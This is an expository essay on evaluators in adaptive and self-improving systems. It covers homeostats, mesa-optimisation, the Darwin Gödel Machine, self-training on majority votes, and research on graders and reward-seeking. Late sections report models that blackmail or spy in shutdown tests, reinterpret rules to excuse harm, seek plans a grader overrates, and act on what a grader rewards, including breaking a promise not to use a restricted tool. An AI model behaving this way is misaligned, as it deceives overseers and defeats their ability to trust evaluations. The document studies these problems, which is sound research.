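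A fever also makes one variable worse so that another can recover. Yoshida and colleagues point out that an agent that minimises deviation over a long period will accept this kind of temporary worsening. A system that reversed every change that raised its current drive would never reach the later recovery.

Laurencon and colleagues tested a critic in a simulated enclosure with several hidden resources. The agent could walk, run, turn, eat and sleep, and grew tired if it moved too long without rest. It began with a fixed drive function but no knowledge of its body or surroundings. It learned one network that predicted how each action would change its state and another, the critic, that predicted its future deviation. After training, the predicted deviation was lowest near whichever resource the agent lacked. Maps of these predictions show that the agent had learned where to go, but not how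 much the critic contributed, because the experiment included no agent without a critic for comparison.

### Dangers met and not yet met

Ashby's spring, which no relay could anticipate, is less of a problem for a system with a critic if the system survives the spring's first release. The critic then lowers its prediction for the positions that lead to the spring, so the system can turn back at one of them while every variable is still within its limits.

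A danger that kills on first contact is a harder case. Keramati and Gutkin argue that their agent can learn to avoid such extremes without reaching them. They simulated agents that started 30 units from the set point and moved one unit up or down at a time. An inexperienced agent moves at random, so its chance of taking z steps in the same direction is 2⁻ᶻ, and it will probably turn back before it gets far. Each step away from the set point also brings a small punishment, which makes the agent less likely to repeat that step. One agent made a million moves without going beyond 40 units.

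Their larger test is less reassuring. Among 100,000 agents making 1,500 moves each, the greatest deviation was 61, so at least one agent would have died while learning if a deviation of 60 had been fatal. The simulation also makes the problem easier than Ashby's, because the drive rises with each step toward danger. Ashby's tasteless poison and stalking cat give the critic no such warning. If similar situations have always ended safely, the critic will predict that this one will too.

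A system can respond to a danger it has never met only if it has information about that danger from some other source. Evolution may have supplied it, as with a fear of heights, or the system may have a model of the world that covers the new case. For example, a person who has never fallen off a cliff can predict what would happen because they have dropped other things.

### Selection and control

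Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* (2019) separates two processes that people call optimisation. In **selection**, a process tries one candidate after another, getting feedback on how good each is, and only the final choice matters. An example is a program that tries thousands of bridge designs. In **control**, a system gets one attempt in the real world, and every action changes what it can do next. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which cannot go back and try another path.

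A chess program selects among imagined continuations to control a real game, in which it can't take back a move. The search compares options inside the program's model, but how good the move was depends on the opponent's actual replies. Even a perfect search may fail if the model is wrong. Demski describes this difference between the model and the real game as one between map and territory.

The homeostat falls between the two. It rejects bad settings, as selection does, but whatever it controls has to survive each trial, as in Ashby's example of the aircraft. With a model, most of those failures would happen in simulation instead. If one setting in a thousand works, random trials on the real aircraft will take a thousand attempts on average. Suppose a model recognises every good setting but also wrongly accepts one bad setting in 500. It will pass about three of every thousand settings,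 one of which works, so the aircraft will need about three real trials on average. Even a rather poor model therefore removes nearly all the real failures. The benefit shrinks if the system picks whichever option has the highest predicted score, because an error in the model may have produced that score.

A system can use a model without comparing options. Demski notes that a missile could track its target and calculate its course from a formula, without considering alternatives. A commenter on the essay gives another example, a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function by algebra. To minimise (x − 3)² + 1, it sets the slope, 2(x − 3), to zero and gets x = 3 without comparing 3 with any other number.

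### Does an optimiser need an objective inside it?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser strictly, as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching. In this report's terms, an optimiser has an evaluator of options and a search that uses it. A thermostat has an evaluator but isn't an optimiser, because it doesn't search through options.

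The definition addresses the concern that training may produce a network that is itself an optimiser, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser, and that its objective may differ from the one used in training. They imagine an agent that learns to reach the doors of mazes in which every door is red. It might have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and it would behave the same way in training in either case. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that had learned to seek red things would skilfully navigate to the furniture. An internal objective can therefore keep a system effective in unfamiliar conditions, whether or not it is the right objective.

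*Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, a post by Matthew Barnett, objects that human beings would not count as mesa optimizers, although they are the standard example of optimisers that evolution produced, because most of what they do doesn't come from an explicit search. In the discussion of the post, Barnett adds that a person making a decision usually considers three or four alternatives at most, so the decision depends mostly on whatever brings those few to mind. Barnett also describes a small network that appears to maximise its number of keys but contains only a simple rule, which is to move toward any key in sight and otherwise follow the wall.

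One reply in the discussion is that occasional comparisons may train the habits. Another compares three prisoners. Alice thinks about escape all day, Bob thinks about it for one hour a day, and Carol would leave only if she found a door open. Five barriers that each work nine times in ten, and fail independently, will hold Carol 99.999 per cent of the time. Bob can arrange for all five to fail together, so for a prison architect he is much more like Alice, although he spends 23 hours a day living like Carol. Similarly, a musician may play from habit most of the week and still improve because of a few hours spent listening to recordings and choosing what to change.

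The definition is therefore useful for identifying one kind of machinery, but too narrow to cover everything that reliably reaches a goal. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent objectives that worry them. One of them explained, in a comment on Demski's essay, that they chose the definition because a system that searches should still pick options that score well when its input is very different, whereas a controller may stop working, but the commenter had little confidence in this argument. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, from the same series, acknowledges that trained rules of thumb are often enough when training uses far more computation than running the network. Its counterexamples were Go, chess and shogi, where the best programs in 2019 combined learned rules with an explicit search.

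### Choosing the standard

All of these systems take their standard as given. Gershman asks how an agent could choose its own. In his framework, the agent picks a goal state, gives itself a reward of 1 for being there and 0 for being anywhere else, and learns to reach it. A **subjective function** is the higher score by which it picks goals, and it depends on the agent's own condition, including what it has already learned. Gershman proposes five criteria for a good one:

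1. It leads the agent to a wide range of goals, without endless loops among a few.
2. It favours goals that the agent can achieve at its present stage, and moves on quickly once the agent has achieved them.
3. It reuses calculations that the agent already makes.
4. It is hard to satisfy by self-deception.
5. It does not depend on arbitrary choices of description, such as whether hunger belongs to the agent or to its environment.

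Maximising reward fails the first criterion, because the agent would keep choosing the nearest easy goal. Gershman suggests maximising **expected prediction error** instead, the discounted sum of the critic's future errors. When we add up those errors, the critic's predictions cancel in pairs, as the drives did, and leave

U = V − V̂

where V is the discounted reward that the agent will really collect in pursuit of the goal and V̂ is the critic's prediction at the start, held fixed for the calculation.

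An agent might have three mazes to choose from. It has mastered the first, where V and V̂ are both 0.9, so U is zero. The second has no exit, so V, V̂ and U are all zero. In the third, the agent would collect 0.6 but the critic predicts only 0.2, so U is 0.4 and the agent chooses this maze. As the critic learns, its prediction rises to 0.6, U falls to zero and the agent moves on to something else.

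Self-deception of the simplest kind doesn't pay. An agent could choose as its goal the state it is already in, and collect a reward at every moment. The critic would soon predict those rewards, and U would vanish. Another trick is to keep expectations low so that ordinary results go on being pleasant surprises. Gershman replies that an agent that learns slowly will collect less reward, and offers a mixed score that counts reward as well:

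αV + (1 − α)U = V − (1 − α)V̂

But low expectations can still raise an agent's score under this formula. With α at ½, an agent that collects 0.8 and expects 0.8 scores 0.4. If its prediction is stuck at 0.2 and it still collects 0.8, it scores 0.7. The low prediction hurts its score only if slow learning cuts the reward below 0.5. So the formula guards better against self-deception about what is rewarding than against predictions that are too low.

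In practice, the agent doesn't know V, so it has to guess from experience which goals are likely to surprise it. If it did know V, its critic could adopt that value and U would be zero everywhere. Gershman accepts that the framework is not yet a fully worked-out algorithm.

Human behaviour gives the idea some support. In experiments that Gershman cites, most four- and five-year-olds told to fetch a pencil took one within easy reach, but children invited to make a game of it preferred pencils they had to jump for. They set themselves a harder goal and pursued it sensibly. *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents* (Horibe and Yoshida, 2024) suggests that such motives might emerge without a special formula if a network with memory learned from homeostatic reward in a changing world. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and reports no experiments.

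Even an agent that chooses its own goals keeps one standard fixed. Gershman's agent can switch from mazes to music, but it doesn't revise the rule that surprise is worth pursuing. Revising that rule would require another rule, and the last rule in the series would be either a built-in criterion or one produced by an outer loop.

### What improvement requires

Each stronger kind of evaluator adds an ability. A critic is a graded signal if it rates only the system's current state, and becomes a judge of options when the system uses it to rate states the system might enter.

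| Ability | What supplies it | Does improvement require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking acceptable conditions | Graded signal | It requires a ranking, but not always a part that computes one |
| Foresight | Critic | Only where the first failure would be too costly |
| Comparing untried options | Judge of options | No, but it saves trials |
| Revising the standard | A part that chooses goals | Only once the old standard has nothing more to offer |

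Ranking comes closest to being indispensable, although natural selection and repeated knocks to the homeostat both rank without a part that computes a score. A trigger can also replace a graded signal if someone or something moves its limit in the right direction. For example, a high-jump bar registers only whether the jumper has touched it, but a jumper who raises it after every clear jump will find out which techniques are better. A microbiologist who raises the dose of antibiotic every week uses the same method.

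Foresight usually only speeds up improvement, because a system that survives its mistakes can learn from them. But an individual needs foresight when its first mistake would be fatal.

Comparing options before trying them saves time and prevents damage, but a system that has time to try them and can withstand the damage will find many of the same improvements. In practice, these savings can determine whether a system improves, as Ashby's waiting times suggest.

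Whether a system must revise its standard to keep improving depends on the standard. A sprinter can try to run faster for a whole career without changing that aim. A drive cannot fall below zero, so an animal at its set point can only get better at staying there, and it needs another standard to improve in any other way.

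## Do today's self-improving AI systems work without an evaluator?

Several AI systems now rewrite their own code or train on their own output, and all the ones described below use an explicit evaluator. The evaluator may be a test that people wrote or a measure the system derives from its own answers. So far, improvement has been more reliable when the evaluator doesn't depend on the system it rates.

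### From proof to benchmark

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the **Gödel machine**, a program that could rewrite any part of itself. It has a utility function, which scores outcomes, and a component that searches for proofs. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes the machine as making a change only after proving that the change raises expected utility. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes that the machine can even replace its proof-searching component on the same condition.

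Most learners can recover from a mistake. A chess program that makes a bad move loses one game, but a program that rewrites itself badly may break the part that distinguishes good rewrites from bad ones. It would then have no way to notice or undo the mistake. The Gödel machine guards against this by requiring proof that a change will help before making it. It is an extreme case of relying on an evaluator, since it never tries a change to find out whether it helps.

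Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) object in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that nobody can prove a change will improve a real AI system without making restrictive assumptions. A tool for running tests, for example, sounds useful to any program that writes code, but it may confuse one that works differently. Instead of requiring a proof, their system changes a copy of itself and tries the copy out on programming problems. A bad change does little harm because the earlier versions still exist.

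The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and Python code that gives the model instructions and tools. The model never changes, but the agent can edit the code. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The copy then attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

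After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real problems in existing software, up from 20 per cent at the start. In a separate run on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The gains also carried over to a different test and a different model. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot. When a newer language model replaced the original, the evolved code solved 59.5 per cent of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19 per cent for the starting code.

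Two controls show that the gains depended on letting improved agents do the rewriting and on keeping an archive of earlier agents. When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon tapered off. When each new agent replaced the last, one bad change made later improvements harder. Even with the archive, scores could still fall for a while, and two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents.

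The benchmark score is an explicit, graded evaluator. It represents how well an agent writes code, and the procedure for picking parents uses it. The researchers could switch to another benchmark without changing the agents. The agents can't edit the benchmark or the procedure for picking parents.

An agent that scores well today may still produce poor descendants, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) rates each agent by the performance of all its descendants. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the machine's makers proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing this performance exactly would be enough to simulate the Gödel machine. In practice, the system has to estimate it from the descendants tested so far, much as a critic estimates the value of a state from what has followed it.

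### Rewriting the rewriter

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed procedure, designed for coding, to turn test results into instructions for the next change. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure editable as well. A **hyperagent** is one body of code that contains both the program that does a task and the program that rewrites it.

Hyperagents were tested on two tasks besides coding: predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, and writing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. During evolution the reward function had to make the robot walk forward, but in the final test it had to raise the robot's body as high as possible. The table gives median scores on the final tests over five runs.

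| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, instructions for coding | 0 | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, instructions adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed rewriter | 0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0 | 0.116 |

The zeros for paper decisions exaggerate the progress, because the starting agent failed by giving its answers in the wrong format, and part of the improvement was learning the format. The difference between hyperagents and the version adapted by hand was also not statistically significant. But the hyperagents matched that version without anyone rewriting their instructions for each task, and the fixed rewriter did much worse.

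A further experiment tested whether the ability to rewrite had improved. The researchers took hyperagents that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots and had them produce programs for grading olympiad mathematics. The original rewriter made no progress in median score over 50 rounds, while the evolved hyperagents made substantial progress. Nearly all of the benefit came from the part of the hyperagents that does the rewriting. No test in the earlier runs had measured skill at rewriting. It spread as a by-product, because agents that had it produced higher-scoring descendants.

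The rest of the evaluation stayed fixed, including the tests and, in the main experiments, the rule for picking parents. The researchers say their results do not yet establish unbounded or accelerating improvement. In the paper task, the evaluator was a record of human reviewers' decisions, which shows that an evaluator need not be a test with an objectively right answer.

### Finding the right test

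AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, improves programs for other purposes in a similar way. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that it keeps a population of programs, uses a language model to vary them and uses an automated evaluator to select among them. A person writes the evaluator, describes the problem and provides a starting program, which can be crude. AlphaEvolve compiles and scores each new program, then returns only the best correct ones to the population.

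Its successes include scheduling work in data centres, simplifying circuits and multiplying matrices, according to *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026). It has also made language model training more efficient, so it has improved the technology it runs on, but not its own search procedure.

Ashby distinguished between choosing a sieve and doing the sifting. AlphaEvolve does the sifting, but its users have found choosing the sieve harder than it was in Ashby's gardener example. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. If an evaluator omits a constraint, the search can find high-scoring solutions that violate it. For example, if an evaluator for packing circles as tightly as possible into a square tolerates small overlaps, the highest-scoring arrangements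 will probably have overlapping circles, and the user will learn about the missing constraint only from the result.

For other problems, it is not clear that anyone could write an evaluator. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* points out that medicine, social science and the study of ecosystems often lack measures that are cheap, clear and not too noisy. Work on *CVEvolve* (2026), a system for discovering ways to process scientific data, notes that systems like AlphaEvolve assume that an evaluation function and the data for it already exist.

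### Learning from one's own answers

Many language models learn mathematics by reinforcement learning with an answer key. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks their final answers against the key, and training makes the correct solutions more likely. Since 2025, researchers have tried taking the reward from the model's own output when there is no key.

In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, a language model answers a question several times, and the most frequent answer is treated as correct. Responses that match it get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) bases the reward on the model's confidence instead of agreement between its answers. The measure of confidence is **self-certainty**, which is high when the probabilities the model gives to every possible next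 word at each step are far from equal. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compares the two methods.

Both measures are explicit evaluators. An engineer could replace the vote with an answer key without changing the rest of the training procedure. But neither measure contains any information from outside the model.

Suppose that a question has only two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability p. *Co-RL* (2026) derives how p changes when the model trains on its own majority vote:

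dp/dt = η p(1 − p) G(p)

where η is the speed of learning and G depends on the number of responses per vote. For three responses, the formula for G comes to

G(p) = √2 p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

This is positive when p is above ½ and negative when it is below. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time on a question will become right nearly every time, and one that is right 40 per cent of the time will become wrong nearly every time. The system has two attractors, and p = ½ is the boundary between their basins. Agreement increases on the way to either, so it cannot distinguish learning the answer from settling on a mistake. (If a question has many possible answers, the right one can win the vote with much less than half, provided that no wrong answer is more common.)

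The calculation also explains how training of this kind can raise scores. Suppose a model is right 70 per cent of the time on 60 questions and 30 per cent of the time on another 40. Its average score is 54 out of 100. If training takes each question to its nearest attractor, the model always gets the first 60 right and the other 40 wrong, so its score rises to 60. That is a real gain, but the untrained model could already have scored about 60 by answering each question many times and taking a vote. Training lets the model reach that score with one answer per question.

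Researchers have to rule out other explanations for such gains. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), which examines when a majority vote can replace an answer key, lists two: the model may have seen the test problems in its earlier training, or the gain may come from a reward unrelated to correctness. A useful control is therefore to train the same model with a meaningless reward. If its score rises as much, the gain should not be attributed to agreement.

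### When the reward rises and the score falls

The gains often don't last. Shafayat and colleagues reported in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) that training on majority votes can end in collapse, and later experiments have found the same with several models. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, a small Llama model trained on mathematics got worse while its reward increased, whether the reward was based on agreement or self-certainty. A small general-purpose Qwen model collapsed on science questions. Only a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics remained stable when rewarded for agreement, and it too collapsed when rewarded for self-certainty, after about 200 training steps.

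*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found, by contrast, that training on self-certainty neither made the model collapse nor improved it much, so the result evidently depends on the model and the training set-up. For voting and several other measures of confidence, collapse came sooner when the model gave 16 or more responses per question. A larger vote reflects the model's existing preference more accurately and so strengthens it faster, which suggests that random error in the vote isn't the problem.

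The calculation for a single question can't fully explain these collapses. It predicts that the model will improve on questions it usually gets right, but in a collapse the model can get worse even on those. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) looks for the cause in what the questions share. If a model has a slight tendency to answer "0", for instance, every question on which "0" wins the vote strengthens that tendency, and the same parameters then push "0" as an answer to all the other questions. A parameter that matters to only one question gets a signal from only that question. When the researchers removed the shared direction of change from their networks, there was no collapse, and when they put it back, collapse returned. Larger training sets made the collapse worse.

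Training usually penalises a model for moving away from a reference model, and the result also depends on whether that reference is updated. Suppose that a model gives a wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, and that one round of training triples the odds of that answer relative to the reference, which raises its probability to 82 per cent. If the reference is always the latest version of the model, the odds triple again in every round, and the probability rises to 93, 98 and 99 per cent. *PowerFlow* (2026) proves that training of this kind converges to a single answer. If the reference stays at the original model, the probability remains at 82 per cent however often the round is repeated. *SIMIT* (2026), which concerns models that process images and text, shows this for exact updates. In this idealised case, a fixed reference keeps the model from converging on the wrong answer, but that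 answer is still more common than before training.

Another remedy is to train two models on each other's votes. The equations in *Co-RL* imply that the model whose accuracy on a question is further from 50 per cent pulls the other's accuracy to the same side of 50 per cent. The second model therefore helps only if it is better on the questions the first gets wrong. A model that is right 40 per cent of the time on a question can learn the answer from one that is right 70 per cent of the time, but a partner that is right only 10 per cent of the time would make it worse.

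### Checking and guessing

It is often easier to recognise a good answer than to produce one. Anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute or two, while solving it may take an hour. Self-training needs a system to be better at selecting answers than at producing them, a difference often called the **generation-verification gap**.

Let p again be the share of right answers among those a system produces. Suppose that a check accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. The share of right answers among those it accepts is then

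ap / (ap + b(1 − p)).

If p is 0.5, a is 0.9 and b is 0.3, 75 per cent of the accepted answers are right, so training on them should help. If b is also 0.9, the share stays at 50 per cent and there is nothing to learn. This happens when a model is as likely to accept its own mistakes as its correct answers. If a check never accepts a wrong answer, b is zero and every accepted answer is right, even if p is one in a million, although the system may then need millions of attempts to find one. Good automatic tests bring b close to zero, which helps to explain why AlphaEvolve can start from a crude program.

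*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) gives an idea of how well a model can judge its own answers. The researchers had a model answer each general-knowledge question in the TriviaQA dataset 16 times, then compared ways of choosing among its answers.

| Way of choosing | Right answers |
|---|---|
| The answer with the highest stated confidence | 77.75% |
| Majority vote | 78.59% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 79.05% |
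| A perfect judge | 87.19% |

On nearly 9 per cent of the questions, the right answer was among the model's 16 answers but lost the vote. Weighting the votes by the model's confidence corrected only about a twentieth of these errors. Even a perfect judge would have failed on another 13 per cent, because the model never produced the right answer. Self-training can therefore stall because the system lacks a good judge or because it lacks good candidate answers, and an outside evaluator fixes only the first problem.

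The pace of AI development also seems to depend on whether results can be checked. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR adds that its index measures tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement.

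Models might remove this limit if they could write good tests for themselves. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes another METR study from the same month, in which models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff did not consider any of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

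### Limits around a score

A system may improve its score while getting worse in ways the score doesn't measure. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tried to detect this while a language model, Qwen3-8B, repeatedly revised its own answers. They used 63 tasks from each of the benchmarks HumanEval (writing code), GSM8K (school mathematics) and TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions). The system scored the quality of each answer, noted any broken rules and wrote a new prompt asking the model to do better.

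To measure drift, the system compared each answer with the model's first answer in four ways and combined the results into a weighted average.

| Signal | What it compares | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Numerical representations of the two answers | 0.38 |
| Distribution | The spread of recent answers and the original spread | 0.29 |
| Structure | Length, number of lines, lists and blocks of code | 0.21 |
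| Vocabulary | How often each word occurs | 0.12 |

The revisions stopped as soon as any of these conditions held:

1. Quality had changed by less than 0.01 for three cycles in a row.
2. The estimated risk of falling back to a lower quality passed a threshold.
3. An answer satisfied none of the task's constraints.
4. The drift index passed its threshold of 0.44.
5. The model reached the maximum of 20 cycles.

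The code score rose from 0.672 to 0.795 and the mathematics score from 0.689 to 0.805, with no broken constraints in either area. The truthfulness score rose only from 0.678 to 0.704, and the model broke constraints 170 times in that area, more than half the time by making things up. Average drift stayed below the threshold in all three areas.

These results provide little evidence about whether the safeguards work, because Sahoo and colleagues did not run the same revisions without them. The paper also gives the share of tasks that converged as 27.5 per cent in one place and 91.5 per cent in another. The experiment is a mild form of self-improvement, because only the model's prompts changed, not its parameters, and the quality score came from comparing answers with a reference solution.

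A more basic limitation of the drift index is that it measures distance from the first answer, not harm. It rises when a later answer corrects a wrong first one, and it stays near zero if the model repeats its first mistake in the same words for 20 cycles. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the index cannot reveal a fault present from the start. Used with a threshold, it is a trigger like the homeostat's relay, except that crossing the limit ends the search instead of prompting another trial.

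They also calculate that if each cycle has a 60 per cent chance of improving the system, the chance of ten improvements in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. A system that can only build on its latest version is therefore likely to have setbacks. The Darwin Gödel Machine can recover from them because its archive preserves earlier versions and its benchmark identifies the good ones.

### Evaluators that nobody designed

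Training might also give a network its own evaluator, as evolution arguably did for *E. coli*. Researchers have looked for something close to this in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Planning ahead helps because the player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a trained network represents a plan from which they could predict its actions about 50 steps ahead. The plan gets longer and better over the first few steps of a level. The network sometimes walks in circles at the start, a habit that training encourages and that gives it more time to compute before it commits to a push.

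*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines how such a plan forms. The network represents planned movements of the agent and the boxes for each square of the board. It seems to connect boxes to targets first, then add the agent's movements where needed. The researchers think this suggests an internal search, although nobody programmed one.

Interventions confirm that these plans affect behaviour, and Taufeeque and colleagues describe the plan in their network as causal. But a plan is not an evaluator, because it represents what the network is going to do, not how good that would be, much as the arms of Watt's governor represent the engine's speed. If a plan gets better, some process must favour good routes, but that process need not score them. It could, for example, extend paths from the boxes and the targets until they meet. Overwriting the finished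 plan can't show whether the network scores routes, because it bypasses whatever produced the plan. A better test would be to find activity that tracks how good a route is, alter only that activity, and see whether the network chooses another route.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a clearer case because its changes are in readable code. One feature it added to itself makes several attempts at a task, then has a language model evaluate them and pick the best. No human wrote this evaluator into the agent. Hyperagents similarly added code to track their own performance across versions. The evolved plasticity rules for walking robots gave the running network no score, but here the outer loop produced an evaluator inside the agent, which can keep using it on problems that have no benchmark.

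## Should an AI's standard be built in or represented?

The Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagents wrote their own evaluators in code, so anyone with the file can see what earns a high rating and change it. A standard that training has spread through the weights of a neural network is not open to reading and editing in this way. A designer choosing between the two has to ask whether people can inspect and correct the standard, whether the system can game it, and whether it will keep working in unforeseen conditions.

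An explicit evaluator makes an AI's standard easier to inspect, because people know where to look. The advantage is smaller if the evaluator is a neural network, since finding it doesn't reveal how it will rate an unusual case. Some built-in standards are also very easy to inspect. An overflow pipe keeps the water in a tank below a certain level without measuring anything, and anyone can see how high the pipe is.

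### Standards trained into the weights

AI companies often write down how a model should behave and then train it on examples, but the examples alone may not determine which standard the model learns. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes an experiment in which Chloe Li and colleagues trained two identical models on the same cheese preferences. Before that, one model had trained on documents that explained the preferences by pro-American values, and the other on documents that explained them by affordability. The first model later favoured pro-American policies, and the second favoured accessible products in art and fashion. Tests on cheese alone would probably not have revealed this difference.

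The same method made models safer in new situations. In tests where an AI agent learns that it faces shutdown and has the opportunity to blackmail or spy, the average rate of misconduct fell from 54 to 7 per cent for one model and from 68 to 5 per cent for another. Documents that explained the reasons for rules worked better than lists of rules alone. Models given only the rules sometimes reinterpreted them to excuse harm, for example by treating their own deletion as an irreversible action, which a rule forbade. The team has not tested whether the benefit lasts through reinforcement learning.

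A trained-in standard can also be hard to remove. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, OpenAI mixed a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and fairness into a model's reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including some in areas the added training had not covered. Hostile prompts and harmful further training affected it less than they affected the original model, yet it still followed helpful instructions.

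The best argument for building a standard in is that it stays with the system wherever it goes, and an attacker can't simply swap it for another. But if the standard is wrong, the same resistance to change makes it harder to correct. OpenAI's list of traits included corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, so the people who might need to fix the standard depend partly on the system having acquired that trait.

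### Plans that fool the judge

Suppose one part of an AI proposes plans for making diamonds and another part, the grader, rates them. If the proposing part aims for high ratings, it will look for plans that the grader overrates as well as for good ones. Critics of this design compare a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about whether his mother thinks he does. The second child gains by deceiving his mother, whereas the first may misjudge how hard he is working but gains nothing from the mistake.

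More searching makes the problem worse. Suppose every plan is worthless and the grader's ratings contain normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest rating will average about 1.5 among ten plans, 3.2 among a thousand and 4.9 among a million, even though the winning plan is always worthless.

The critics object to making the rating itself the AI's goal. They accept rewards in training, which can shape a system without becoming its aim, and they accept a person comparing a few plans and picking the one that feels best. Stopping the AI from tampering with the grader would not be enough. An agent that judges each possible future by its present scoring rule has no reason to replace that rule, but it still has a reason to seek futures that the rule overrates.

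Defenders reply that a system has to judge its plans by a learned score when nobody can demonstrate the task and real trials are scarce. Programs that play Go do this very successfully. Defenders also say that caring about the right thing doesn't prevent disasters. A child who wanted to work hard, and who had read a little neuroscience, might ask a friend to operate on his brain to stop him daydreaming. The critics accept this, but say the child would have made the mistake by accident, whereas a system that seeks high ratings searches for such mistakes. The critics describe their own account of how an AI could come to care directly about diamonds as speculative.

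The calculation above also overstates the case, because real plans differ in merit. If merit varies as much as the grader's errors do, and both follow a bell curve, the best-rated of a thousand plans has an average rating of about 4.6, and half of that reflects real merit. Searching then helps, but it stops helping when large errors are more common than large merits, which is likely if some plans exploit the grader's weaknesses. The critics' argument is therefore strong against unlimited search under a learned grader, but weak against comparing a handful of options or using a grader, such as a proof checker, that almost never accepts a wrong answer.

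### Models that learn what earns reward

During training, the grader is outside the model, but the model may learn what the grader rewards and act on that. In one test, researchers asked a model for a random odd number, and a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model answered 4. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this **reward-seeking** and presents a way to measure it.

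They took two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles, papers and textbooks. One copy's documents implied that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the Python language, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers calculated

grader gap = (share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (share when the grader prefers loops).

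If the shares are 70 and 30 per cent, the gap is 40 points. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, and one that sides with users has a negative gap. The parties must conflict, because otherwise a model might write comprehensions because the documents had made them familiar, or because it inferred that users liked them too.

The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a capabilities-focused training run without safety training. The grader gap tended to be larger in later versions. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed close to zero. In another test, models had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that they could not finish the task without it. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether its documents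 said that graders reward honesty or task completion, but this made little difference for the early version.

As a check, Højmark and colleagues measured models that another laboratory had deliberately trained to cheat for reward. One model had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. In a second model, which had picked up cheating less thoroughly, the gap changed far less.

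One can also tell a working evaluator from a mathematical description by altering the supposed score and checking whether behaviour follows. Here it did, so something in the late versions represents what the grader rewards, and their actions depend on it. The experiment doesn't establish that this representation is a separate part of the network, because the extra training can change weights throughout. The result does complicate safety testing. A model may do well on an honesty test because it predicts that the test will reward honesty, and punishing its lies may only update its predictions about what is rewarded.

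The result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

Researchers are also trying to explain why reinforcement learning would make such a trait more common. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that spread a trait. They want to use such measurements to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. For example, *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to propose that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if training is varied enough.

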